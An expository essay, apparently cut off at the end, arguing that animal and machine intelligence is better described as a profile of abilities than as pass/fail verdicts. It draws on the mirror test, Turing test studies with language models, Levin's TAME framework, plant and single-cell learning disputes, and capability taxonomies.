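# Describing a System's Intelligence by Kind and Amount Instead of Testing for It with a Yes or No

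## What yes-or-no tests of intelligence show and what they miss

Researchers have often studied intelligence in animals and machines by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether an animal recognises itself or whether a machine can think. They set a task, fix a standard for passing and report which systems meet it. Psychologists, biologists and AI researchers have also developed ways to describe a system by the kinds of ability it has and the amount of each. The best-known yes-or-no tests are the mirror test for animals and the Turing test for machines, and these two show most of the strengths and weaknesses of such tests.

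### The mirror test

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup devised the mirror test in 1970 to find out whether chimpanzees recognise themselves. As he recounted in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), he kept wild-born, preadolescent chimpanzees each alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, called and made threats at the reflection, as they would at another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces.

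Gallup interpreted this as self-recognition but worried that others would not accept his interpretation, so he added a stricter test. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, painted a red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear, and let the animal wake with no mirror in sight. The dye had no smell or feel (Gallup had tried it on his own skin), and the chimpanzee could not see either spot without a mirror. He counted how often it touched the marked places, then brought the mirror back and counted again. Touches rose more than 25-fold. He put the same marks on chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror before, and they ignored the marks.

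Monkeys failed the mirror test. Gallup gave several species of macaque up to 21 days with a mirror, and later gave one crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours over five months, but none showed convincing signs of recognizing itself. People came to divide species into two groups, with humans, great apes and a few later additions such as bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants and magpies in one, and nearly all other species in the other.

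The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, later passed the mirror mark test. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, chose it because it can see small spots on skin and has a reason to act on them. They argued that a wrasse that took its reflection for another fish would bite at the glass, which would count as a failure. The marked fish instead scraped their throats on the floor of the tank. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reports that all 14 new fish scraped when they had a brown mark on the throat, and only when a mirror was present. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result for all ten fish in a third experiment.

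The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), doubted the first of these results. The researchers had injected the colour under the skin, which probably irritates the fish. Fish given a colourless injection did not scrape, so irritation alone cannot explain the scraping, but irritation combined with seeing the mark might. Rhesus monkeys behave similarly, ignoring a purely visual mark but using a mirror to groom around a surgical implant in the head. De Waal therefore placed the wrasse with the monkeys, below the apes. Kohda and colleagues hold that their 2022 experiments rule this explanation out.

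De Waal's larger objection was to sorting animals into those that pass the mark test and those that fail it. Animals that fail respond to mirrors in different ways. A robin keeps attacking its reflection in a window, while cats and dogs soon learn to ignore theirs. Monkeys and African grey parrots can use a mirror to find objects they cannot see directly. Female capuchin monkeys, on first meeting a mirror, made about 38 times more eye contact with the reflection than with a strange monkey, so they evidently do not take it for a stranger, even if they do not take it for themselves. De Waal proposed a scale with no zero, because every animal needs some sense of its own body, if only to judge whether a branch will hold its weight. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020) contains a similar scheme, in which the lowest grade of selfhood is telling changes in oneself from changes in the world.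 The mark test is relevant to a higher grade, awareness of one's body as a lasting object.

People learned very little from these verdicts about the animals' other abilities. The wrasse passes and the macaque fails, but nobody infers that the wrasse is cleverer. Macaques can tell a cursor they control from one that moves by itself. That is surely self-knowledge too, but nobody could infer it from the mirror verdict. *Self-awareness in fish?* (Morin, 2023) makes a similar point about passing, arguing that even if the wrasse has a mental image of its own face, that is one tiny part of self-awareness.

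A failed test is even harder to interpret. The wrasse in the 2022 study scraped only at marks that looked like parasites, so the same fish would have failed with a mark of another colour. Gallup found that wild-born chimpanzees touched their marks 13.5 times as often as chimpanzees reared in isolation, which showed no sign of recognising themselves. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, suspect that many recorded failures in other species are false negatives.

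### The Turing test

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by polling people on what they mean by "think", and he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that two figures often cited with the test, five minutes of questioning and a 70% rate of correct identification, come from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000 and were not part of the criterion.

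In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran what is now the usual version of the test. They first circulated their results in 2025. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine, both of whom tried to seem human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which one seemed to be the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers.

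Three of the machines were large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it. Some versions got instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background on the game and recent news. Others also got a "persona", an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check on the interrogators.

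| System | Games in which interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its rate was not significantly below the 50% that guessing would give, and both models passed with the persona. In a later run with fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 reached 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. A language model has since passed a three-party test in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026).

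The verdicts are nearly useless as a guide to the machines' other abilities. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 human in 36% of games when it had no character to play and 73% when it had one, though it presumably knew no more mathematics in the second case. GPT-4o, which can translate between languages and write working computer code, scored about the same as ELIZA, which can do neither. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. That would explain why interrogators judged GPT-4.5 human more often than they did the actual humans.

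### Three faults

The choice of pass mark can determine the result of a yes-or-no test. If the standard is Turing's prediction, which requires fooling interrogators 30% of the time, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass even without the persona, but they fail if the mark is 50%. Applying Turing's actual criterion would require knowing how often interrogators confuse a man with a woman, and Jones and Bergen used chance instead.

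The statistical rule is also a choice. Against the online workers, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games, or 42%. To see whether that is significantly below 50%, one divides the shortfall by its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation:

z = (0.421 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 76) ≈ −1.4

That is too small a departure to count as significant, so with this group the model met the standard. If it had won the same share of four times as many games, z would have been about −2.8, so a larger experiment would have turned the same model's pass into a failure. Jones and Bergen do not call this version a robust pass, since the undergraduates did identify it as a machine. They also knew that a machine could pass because interrogators were careless, which is why they included ELIZA. But the interrogators' success in identifying ELIZA proves only that the experiment could detect a gap as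 wide as ELIZA's.

With animals, researchers often have to choose how many individuals must pass, and in how many trials, before the species counts as passing. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, gave four belugas a mirror and then mark-tested two of them. One adult female passed one of the initial mark tests in a series. Whether belugas count as having self-recognition then depends on whether one success by one whale is enough.

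A system can also pass a test in more than one way. Experimenters have trained macaques, over thousands of rewarded trials, to touch marks in front of a mirror, which de Waal considers about as informative as teaching a monkey to type a line of Shakespeare. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a machine can pass the Turing test: its text may not differ from human text, or it may differ in ways that the judges miss. They collected answers to short stories from people and from GPT-5, and asked judges to tell them apart. They scored the judges by d′, a measure of discrimination where 0 means none. People scored 0.27 when asked to find the human answer and 0.77 when asked to find the machine's. GPT-5, as a judge, scored about 2 on both. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors sorted the answers with 92.5%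 accuracy. So when people can barely tell two sets of text apart, it may be because they miss the differences. Even a well-chosen pass mark can't distinguish between the processes behind the same behaviour, which requires separate methods.

The remaining fault, the most obvious and probably the most serious, is that a yes-or-no verdict discards all differences among the systems that pass and among those that fail. Suppose four systems take a test with 100 tasks and a pass mark of 60.

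| System | Tasks solved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Fail |
| B | 59 | Fail |
| C | 61 | Pass |
| D | 99 | Pass |

B and C get opposite verdicts although they differ by only two tasks, while A and B get the same verdict despite differing by 54, as do C and D despite differing by 38. The two-task difference may also be luck. A system with a 60% chance of succeeding at each task will typically score about five tasks above or below 60, so it will pass on some days and fail on others. If A, B and C are successive versions of one program, someone who sees only the verdicts will report that the ability arrived suddenly with the third version, when most of the improvement came between the first and the second.

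Reporting the score gives some of the information that a yes or no leaves out, but not all of it. If half the tasks test memory and half test planning, a system that solves 50 memory tasks and 11 planning tasks scores 61, as does a system that solves 11 memory tasks and 50 planning tasks. The two systems have opposite strengths, which matters for nearly any practical use.

### The case for a yes or no

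None of this makes such tests worthless. Some decisions have only two outcomes, and whoever has to make one needs a line somewhere.

Some abilities may also really be all or nothing, and Gallup's results are the best evidence for this. Chimpanzees began to show signs of recognition within two or three days, while the macaque showed none after five months, which does not look like a small difference in degree. Gallup suggested that animals may differ by degrees in self-awareness, but that self-recognition becomes possible only above a certain level. This view is coherent, and nothing in de Waal's list of mirror behaviours refutes it, since a gradient can have a threshold. But finding out whether there is one requires measuring the gradient, and Gallup acknowledged that he had not done so. He wrote that he had designed his techniques to establish that self-recognition exists, "not to quantify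 the capacity".

Yes-or-no tests can also make claims about intelligence easier to check. Gallup added the dye because an observer's impression that a chimpanzee "knows itself" is easy to dispute, whereas anyone can count touches. The precise criterion also made the dispute over the wrasse productive. De Waal could object that the experiment broke a specific condition, that the mark be purely visual, and Kohda's group could vary the marks in follow-up experiments. Turing's game has a related merit because interrogators can ask what they like and press on any weakness they notice, which a fixed list of questions does not allow.

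### Description by kind and amount

The alternative to a single verdict is to describe which abilities a system has, how much of each, under what conditions, and by what process. For example, a wrasse with a mirror responds to a parasite-like mark on its own throat. In the 2023 experiment, it scraped about 2.9 times an hour, compared with none before it could see the mirror. It does not respond to marks that look unlike parasites, and researchers still disagree about whether it recognises itself or does something simpler. This description is longer than "passes" but more useful, and it can still include a zero or a sharp threshold where the evidence supports one.

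*Performance* is what a system did on a given set of tasks under given conditions. For example, GPT-4.5 with its persona won 185 of 254 five-minute games. A *capacity*, or *ability*, is a lasting property of a system that explains its performance across many tasks. De Waal describes chimpanzees that use his sunglasses as mirrors to look at their teeth, and others that turn round to inspect an injury on the back. If the same animals also touch Gallup's dye, a single capacity to connect the reflection with their own body would explain all three behaviors.

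Since nobody can observe a capacity directly, researchers rely on an *operational definition*, which specifies what to do and what to observe to decide whether, or how far, a term applies. Gallup's definition is roughly that an animal recognises itself if, after being marked without its knowledge on a spot it cannot see unaided, it touches the mark much more often with a mirror than without one. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can have a clear operational definition and still have low construct validity. By Jones and Bergen's own account, the Turing test is fairly valid as a measure of how human a machine seems in a short chat, but much less valid as a measure of intelligence, which was Turing's purpose for it.

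## Deciding which system is described, at what scale and for what purpose

GPT-4.5 did about twice as well in the Turing test with a persona as without one, so anyone describing how human it can seem has to decide whether the persona is part of the system. A company that plans to release a chatbot with a persona needs the result with that persona. Someone who wants to know what the model learned in training would do better to try several personas and report the range of results. A statement about "GPT-4.5" should make clear whether the name includes the persona.

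Memory raises the same problem. A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, because its internal settings stay fixed while people use it. If a developer adds a file where the program saves notes and looks them up later, the model and the file together can recall a user's name after a month.

Biologists also have to choose a scale, because the parts of a body do a lot on their own. The small tubes in a newt's kidney are normally eight to ten cells around in cross section. When experimenters make the cells larger, fewer of them form each tube, and when the cells are huge, a single cell bends around on itself and still leaves a proper channel. Michael Levin (2022) uses this case in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* to show what a change of scale can reveal. Someone recording individual cells would see two unrelated behaviours, joining up with neighbours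 and bending, and would have to look at the whole tube to see that both produce the same result. The same choice arises with an ant and its colony. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, cite evidence that ant colonies fall for visual illusions, which describes the colony's response and need not be true of any single ant.

### One flatworm described twice

Planarians are small flatworms with a simple brain and an unusual ability to regrow from fragments. One can describe a planarian as an animal that behaves or as tissue that builds a body, and the two descriptions are very different.

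If the system described is a whole planarian, the obvious question is whether it learns. From 1955 onwards, psychologists reported that planarians would learn to contract at a light if an electric shock regularly followed it. One later review counted 36 successes and seven published failures. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) repeated the work in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*. Twelve worms received three seconds of light with a shock in the last second. Twelve others received as many lights and shocks, but separately and in random order. Shocks alone might make worms react more to light, so the evidence for learning would be a larger increase in the paired group than in the other. Neither group's responses increased. In the paired group, they changed by −0.02 per block of trials, compared with +1.40 in the original 1967 experiment. Three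 further procedures also failed, and results from software that tracked the worms' shape matched the human scores on the one procedure where the researchers used it.

The same kind of worm, described as tissue, has a memory that experimenters can rewrite. A pattern of voltage across the body helps determine how many heads a fragment will grow. Levin describes experiments in which drugs changed this pattern in worms that still had one head and looked normal. When the experimenters cut out the middle of such a worm, the middle piece grew a head at each end. They cut the two-headed worms again, in water without the drug, and the pieces grew two heads again, although nobody had altered their genes. A different electrical treatment brought back the one-headed form.

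The two results seem contradictory only if both are labeled "memory in flatworms" without saying which system was studied and on what task. The worm's behavior showed no sign that it connected a light with a shock that followed a few seconds later, while its tissue can hold a new body plan through repeated injuries. Kelso and colleagues don't claim that planarians can't learn. They allow that the worms may have changed since the 1960s, or that the old reports left out a crucial detail.

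### Levin's framework

Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, wanted a way to compare systems as different as these, including ones that engineers have only begun to build. He calls his approach TAME, for Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere. He uses "cognition" to mean, roughly, whatever happens between perception and action that lets a system use the past and anticipate the future.

He holds that no sharp line separates cognition from "just physics". Evolution did not produce true cognition in a single generation, and an embryo does not acquire real preferences at a single moment. Engineers could also combine a human brain with a little robotics, or a robot with a few cultured brain cells, or build anything in between, and nobody has proposed a convincing proportion of brain to machine at which thinking starts.

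This is a good argument against anyone who insists on a line but cannot say where it falls. It is weaker as proof that no abrupt change exists. Water warms gradually but still boils at a definite point, and Gallup's macaques may have been below a similar point for self-recognition. Levin accepts that there are great transitions in ability and denies only that anyone has shown them to be all-or-nothing. Others who think in degrees draw a boundary in a different place. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, puts all living things on one spectrum but reserves cognition proper for them, arguing that nonliving matter does not maintain itself.

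Levin defines intelligence as competence in reaching goals in any space. A "space" is a set of states a system could be in, such as places in a room, combinations of active genes or possible shapes of a body. A "goal", as in control engineering, is a state that the system works towards and corrects departures from, the way a thermostat does with temperature. Levin's group made tadpoles with their eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places. Most still became largely normal frogs, because the organs moved along unusual paths, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped when the face was right. By Levin's definition, this is intelligent behaviour in the space of body shapes, though nothing in it resembles an ordinary decision.

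Competence in this sense has degrees. A dog that sees food through a fence has to walk away from it to get round the fence, and a system that can only move closer will stay stuck. Levin therefore judges how intelligent a system is by how well it uses memory and prediction to escape such traps. He also compares systems by how far their goals extend in space and time. A bacterium follows a nearby chemical gradient. A rat plans a little but can't care about what happens in the next town in two months' time, and a person may work for a result that will come after their death.

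### From rewiring to argument

Levin proposes placing real systems on an "axis of persuadability", which orders them by the kind of method that works best for changing what they do.

A mechanical clock is at one end of the range. The only way to change its behaviour is to alter its parts, which requires detailed knowledge of how they work together.

A thermostat is easier to control because it stores a goal value. To change the temperature, a person needs to know where that value is stored and how to reset it, but can leave the heating to the machine. The flatworm's tissue appears to work the same way, at least for the number of heads. The experimenters changed a stored pattern, and the cells built the heads.

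Reward and punishment work on many animals. Experimenters have trained pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Producing the same behavior by controlling the bird's neurons one at a time would mean reading its visual signals, sorting them correctly and then forcing it to walk to a button. The trainer can ignore all of that because the pigeon changes its internal goals in response to what happens to it.

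People are at the far end. An argument can change their plans and values, and the effect may last for decades even though very little energy passes between speaker and listener. Levin adds the condition that the listener must understand the reason and not merely react to a signal. The persona text doubled GPT-4.5's success, but that alone doesn't show that the model responds to reasons, since text can also act as a signal. To test this, an experimenter would have to give the model good and bad arguments of the same length and tone, and see whether only the good ones changed its behaviour.

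The axis has many intermediate points, and Levin warns against reading it as a ladder of evolutionary progress.

### Placing a system by experiment

For Levin, we find a system's place on the axis by trying different methods on it and comparing the prediction and control each gives with the knowledge and effort it takes. For example, someone unfamiliar with thermostats who wants a room at 22 °C in the evening could try each method for 20 evenings and then make this comparison.

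| Method | Hours of study and work | Evenings at 22 °C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Rewiring the heater | 10 | 19 |
| Turning the dial | 0.1 | 19 |
| Praising the heater when the room is warm | 10 | 1 |

Rewiring the thermostat gains 18 evenings for ten hours' work, or 1.8 per hour. Turning the dial gains the same 18 for six minutes' work, or 180 per hour, and praise gains nothing. The thermostat therefore belongs with systems that have a goal value to reset. If it breaks, though, the dial is useless and the thermostat has to be repaired like a clock. Similarly, argument works on people but doesn't mend their broken bones, so a system's place on the axis depends on the purpose.

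Comparing methods by ratio can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose training raises an animal's success rate on a task by 60 percentage points and takes 10 hours of work, while brain stimulation raises it by 90 points and takes 100 hours. Training gains 6 points per hour and stimulation only 0.9, but someone who needs a gain of 80 points can't use training, so the required level of control has to be considered before the ratio.

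The ratio between control and effort also depends on whose effort counts. Training a pigeon takes little effort partly because people have trained animals for thousands of years, and a laboratory that already owned a perfect brain interface would get a different ratio from the same bird. Levin gives no unit for control or effort and no rule for counting inherited knowledge. His comparison can therefore rank methods for one system in one laboratory, but it can't yet score a pigeon and a flatworm on a common scale. Chis-Ciure and Levin have since proposed a measure, search efficiency, that compares a system's search with a blind search.

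### The intentional stance

The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or from the *intentional stance*, which means treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires and assuming it will do what makes sense in light of them. People who play chess against a computer usually take the intentional stance, predicting its moves by assuming it wants to protect its queen rather than by reading its code.

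Levin calls his approach a variant of Dennett's, but he puts more weight on control and has several grades where Dennett has one broad category of agents. He judges a stance by what an experimenter can do with it, and this test can count against attributing cognition to a system. Levin argues that nobody should say a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of thermos cognition predicts anything that thermodynamics doesn't. In contrast, Newton's laws can't be used to predict which way a living mouse at the top of a hill will run.

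### Stretched words and missing representations

The philosopher Fred Adams objected in 2018 that biologists who write of plants and bacteria "learning" or "deciding" have changed the meaning of the words. Information from a sensor stops a garage door when something is in its way, but the door doesn't think, and Adams says the same of a plant that folds its leaves in the cold. He holds that real cognition requires representations, which are internal states that stand for something, present it in a particular way and can be false. He considers the intentional stance harmless as a metaphor and objects only when people take it literally.

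Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, reply that plants do much more than garage doors. The mallow *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keeps doing so for days without any sun to follow. Adams answered this example by saying that it depends on the mechanism. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo rightly point out that whether a plant anticipates the sunrise is a separate question from how it does so. They also fairly object that Adams, by demanding concepts, risks excluding most animals along with the plants.

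Their case for learning in plants is much weaker, because it relies partly on a 2016 experiment by Monica Gagliano and colleagues with pea seedlings in Y-shaped mazes. A fan signalled which arm would later have light. When tested with the light off, 62% of the seedlings trained with the fan and light on the same side grew towards the fan, and 69% of those trained with them on opposite sides grew away from it. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the test with more plants and a scorer who did not know how each had been trained. The fan made no significant difference in either condition (p = 0.34 with 121 plants and p = 0.39 with 82).

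The replication also has a weakness. Markel's untreated seedlings had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light they had seen, whereas Gagliano's always did, so any effect of the fan was harder to detect. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, called the protocol unsuitable, and Markel answered that the differences between the set-ups could not explain the failure to replicate. Until someone reproduces the original result, it is a poor basis for saying that peas learn by association.

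Chis-Ciure and Levin try to meet Adams's demand for representations directly, by arguing that the flatworm's voltage pattern stands for the number of heads to grow after an injury, which can differ from the number the worm has now. This shows that the tissue stores a goal, but a goal isn't false when the world fails to match it. A thermostat set to 22 °C in a room at 15 °C isn't wrong about the room's temperature. To satisfy Adams, the tissue would need a state that registers present conditions and sometimes gets them wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that growing tissue does make errors of perception, but the head-number example doesn't show one. The example also doesn't show the tissue representing one thing in two different ways, which is another of Adams's requirements.

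So the reply succeeds only in part, and flatworm tissue may well lack cognition in Adams's sense. A description by kind and amount loses little by this, because it can state without the word "cognition" that the tissue stores a target number of heads, that experimenters can rewrite that number and that the number survives repeated cutting. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, similarly suggests that looking at plants this way may be more useful for guiding research into particular abilities and their causes than for settling whether plants are cognitive. Adams's warning about words still applies. If we say that tissue "remembers", readers will expect it to forget, or to confuse similar things, and each expectation needs its own experiment.

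### Functions without a lineage

Carrie Figdor, also a philosopher, objects instead that defining abilities by function ignores evolutionary history. Biologists class a human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk as the same trait because of shared ancestry, though they look very different. The eyes of flies and mammals have similar functions, but as eyes they have separate origins. If decision making is defined as combining information from several sources and acting on it, then people and bacteria both do it, and a computer might too. Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, argues that meeting such a definition can't establish that two species have the same evolved ability. Figdor concludes only that those who ascribe cognition to all life need evidence about descent and structure, not that cells lack it.

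Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that cognitive terms are claims about which tools work on a system, and that new discoveries and new means of control justify them. This answer is sufficient for prediction and control. An animal trainer does not need a family tree, and a computer program has no biological ancestry to trace. But the answer fails for explaining evolution, which Levin also aims to do. He proposes that animals' ability to solve problems in ordinary space is a variant of a much older ability of cells to solve problems in metabolism and body shape. Similar abilities can arise independently, so he would have to show that these share a common descent. Figdor (2024), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, separates approaches based on human cognition, on control systems and on evolutionary descent, and treats each as the basis of a valid research programme.

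### Can a single cell learn?

The third dispute is about evidence. In *habituation*, an organism responds less and less to something that keeps happening. In *associative learning*, it connects two things, as when a dog salivates at a sound that has regularly come before food. *Where Association Ends* (Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than a century of experiments and found no adequate evidence of associative learning in plants or in single-celled organisms such as paramecia.

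Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that such experiments are difficult, but argue that there is no clear border between simple learning and cognition, since the same neural circuits can support both. This doesn't answer Loy and colleagues, because having no clear border between two abilities can't make up for missing evidence of one of them.

The evidence for habituation is better. A slime mould, a giant single cell, at first avoided crossing a bridge of bitter quinine to reach food, but became less reluctant over five days. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of this research, reports that slime moulds habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, which rules out fatigue or a general loss of sensitivity. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds, contracts when jolted but stops after repeated jolts. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that the molecular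 machinery responsible resembles that of neurons.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions from Loy and colleagues about associative learning in single cells. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) reexamined Beatrice Gelber's neglected experiments on paramecia and argued that the old criticisms of them could be reinterpreted. In *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues (2021) reported conditioning in more than one species. Samuel Gershman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, has since found associative learning in *Stentor*, and told the science site Refractor that the result was a surprise. He and two other researchers had been unable to condition flatworms, so on present evidence a cell with no neurons has passed a kind of test that an animal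 with a brain failed. Loy and colleagues' conclusion was reasonable in 2021 but is now in doubt for single cells, though not for plants.

### Relative to a purpose, or subjective?

Levin says that an estimate of a system's intelligence depends on the observer and reveals the observer's limits as well as the system's. Most of this dependence doesn't make the estimate a matter of taste. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 km/h relative to the ground, and anyone can check both figures. Similarly, once a researcher has stated the system's boundary, the desired result and the method, how well the method works is a matter of fact. Other laboratories can test the researcher's claim and find that it doesn't hold, as happened with the flatworms. Dennett took a similar view of belief, which he considered objective but discernible only to those who adopt the right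 strategy of prediction.

An observer's ignorance is a different problem, because it makes the estimate uncertain, and often too low, without changing which system is being estimated. Someone who has never thought of training pigeons will place them too near the clock, and a failed attempt to control a pigeon some other way shows only that the method tried didn't work.

The description becomes subjective if the observer picks the goal after watching the system. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that observers define the spaces in which they judge a system, and with enough freedom they can make anything look competent. For example, an observer could say that a marble in a bowl "seeks" the bottom because it returns there after every push. To avoid this, an observer can name the goal in advance and then add an obstacle that forces the system to move away from the goal before reaching it. A marble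 will never climb over the rim to reach a deeper bowl next to its own, whereas a dog may well find its way around a fence.

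## Choosing the kinds of ability to report

After choosing a system and a purpose for describing it, researchers still have to decide which abilities to list. The easiest way is to borrow a list from human psychology. Another is to work out what various tasks require of any person, animal or machine that attempts them. When researchers disagree about a particular ability, such as understanding causes, they can split it into parts and report on each part separately.

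### Lists from human psychology

The best-known list of human abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, which has general intelligence at the top, ten broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo lists the broad abilities as fluid intelligence (roughly, reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (roughly, acquired knowledge), quantitative reasoning, reading and writing, short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, processing speed and reaction time.

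Psychologists found these groups by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together, so the groups may not hold for anything other than people. Hernández-Orallo warns that different abilities can end up under one heading only because they go together in humans. For example, long multiplication and turning a word problem into a sum both count as quantitative reasoning, and children who are good at one are often good at the other. But a pocket calculator can do long multiplication and can't turn a word problem into a sum. Similar abilities can also end up under separate headings, because people may use different parts of the brain for them.

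Processing speed is a difficult case. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Moving a program to a chip that runs twice as fast halves its response time without changing its answers. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, and that it matters in practice. A self-driving car, for example, has to notice a hazard in time to avoid it. A description of a machine should therefore include speed, but as a fact about its performance on stated hardware.

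Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and do something with it, is a harder case. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, and this limits much of their thinking, so asking someone to repeat a list of digits is informative. A language model has the whole list in its input each time it produces the next word, so repeating a hundred digits may show very little about how well it will keep track of a long calculation. Burnell and colleagues point out that mechanisms such as short-term memory are specific to humans and may be irrelevant to AI. They prefer to measure how well a system keeps track of information, whatever mechanism it uses. They also group working memory with planning and self-control rather than with memory, because it draws on memory, attention and sometimes reasoning together, and a low score would not show which of these had failed.

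### Lists based on what tasks demand

One can instead define an ability by what a task requires. For instance, a task requires navigation if the solver must move itself or something else between places by a safe route, whether the solver is a rat or a delivery robot.

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) introduced a list of 14 abilities meant for both people and machines. Hernández-Orallo and Vold took existing lists from human psychology, animal research and AI, matched the synonyms and merged what remained. Hernández-Orallo recommends giving each ability a rubric for deciding whether a task needs it. The list can then connect things that have no other common measure. *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) used 14 abilities to link 59 kinds of work task with 328 AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

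Burnell and colleagues list ten "faculties". They took these from research on people but define each by what a system can accomplish, however it does so. The two lists match up roughly as follows.

| The 14 abilities | Nearest of DeepMind's ten faculties |
|---|---|
| Visual processing; auditory processing | Perception |
| Sensorimotor interaction | Perception; generation (producing text, speech or actions) |
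| Language comprehension and expression | Perception; generation |
| Communication | Generation; social cognition |
| Attention and search | Attention |
| Memory processes | Memory |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Learning |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Reasoning |
| Planning, decision making and acting | Executive functions |
| Navigation | Problem solving |
| Modelling other minds and social interaction | Social cognition |
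| Emotion and self-control | Social cognition; executive functions |
| Metacognition (judging one's own abilities and chances of success) | Metacognition |

The two lists differ most in how they treat language. The list of 14 has separate entries for language and communication, whereas Burnell and colleagues put reading under perception, writing under generation and picking up new vocabulary under learning. The 14 would be more convenient for someone choosing a system to translate letters, but Burnell and colleagues' ten would be more useful for finding out why a system writes well and yet misreads its instructions.

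Problem solving and social cognition are "composite" faculties in the DeepMind framework, which means they combine several of the other eight. A system could reason and plan well but still solve problems badly if it failed to combine the two. A system that was poor at both seems unlikely to solve a wide range of problems. Averaging all ten scores would therefore count planning and reasoning more than once.

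Burnell and colleagues propose filling in a profile by testing a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculating what share of them the system beats. They concede that researchers still have to show how a weakness in one faculty affects real work. Good tests are also scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the evaluations the framework needs.

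### Splitting one disputed ability

Researchers who study animal minds disagree about whether crows understand causes. Dennett called the two sides in such disputes romantics, who credit animals with humanlike abilities, and killjoys, who look for a simpler explanation. *Towards ending the animal cognition war* (Starzak and Gray, 2021) argues that much of the disagreement is over the word "understand". Some killjoys reserve it for reasoning about abstract relations and unseen forces, while many romantics require far less. The two camps would probably agree on which problems a crow can solve in most cases.

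Starzak and Gray therefore put off the question of understanding and describe what an animal does with information about causes, on three dimensions.

*Sources* are the ways an animal can learn about causes. It can act and see what happens, watch another animal act, or watch events that no animal caused, as when wind shakes apples from a tree.

*Integration* is how well a system combines what it has learned. This includes combining information from different sources. In one experiment, two-year-old children learned that one event predicted another, but did not use this knowledge to cause the second event themselves. Integration also includes combining knowledge that one thing affects another with knowledge of the pushing, touching or supporting that connects them. Chimpanzees choosing a tool to pull in food seemed to understand that the tool must touch the food, but not what else it had to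 do.

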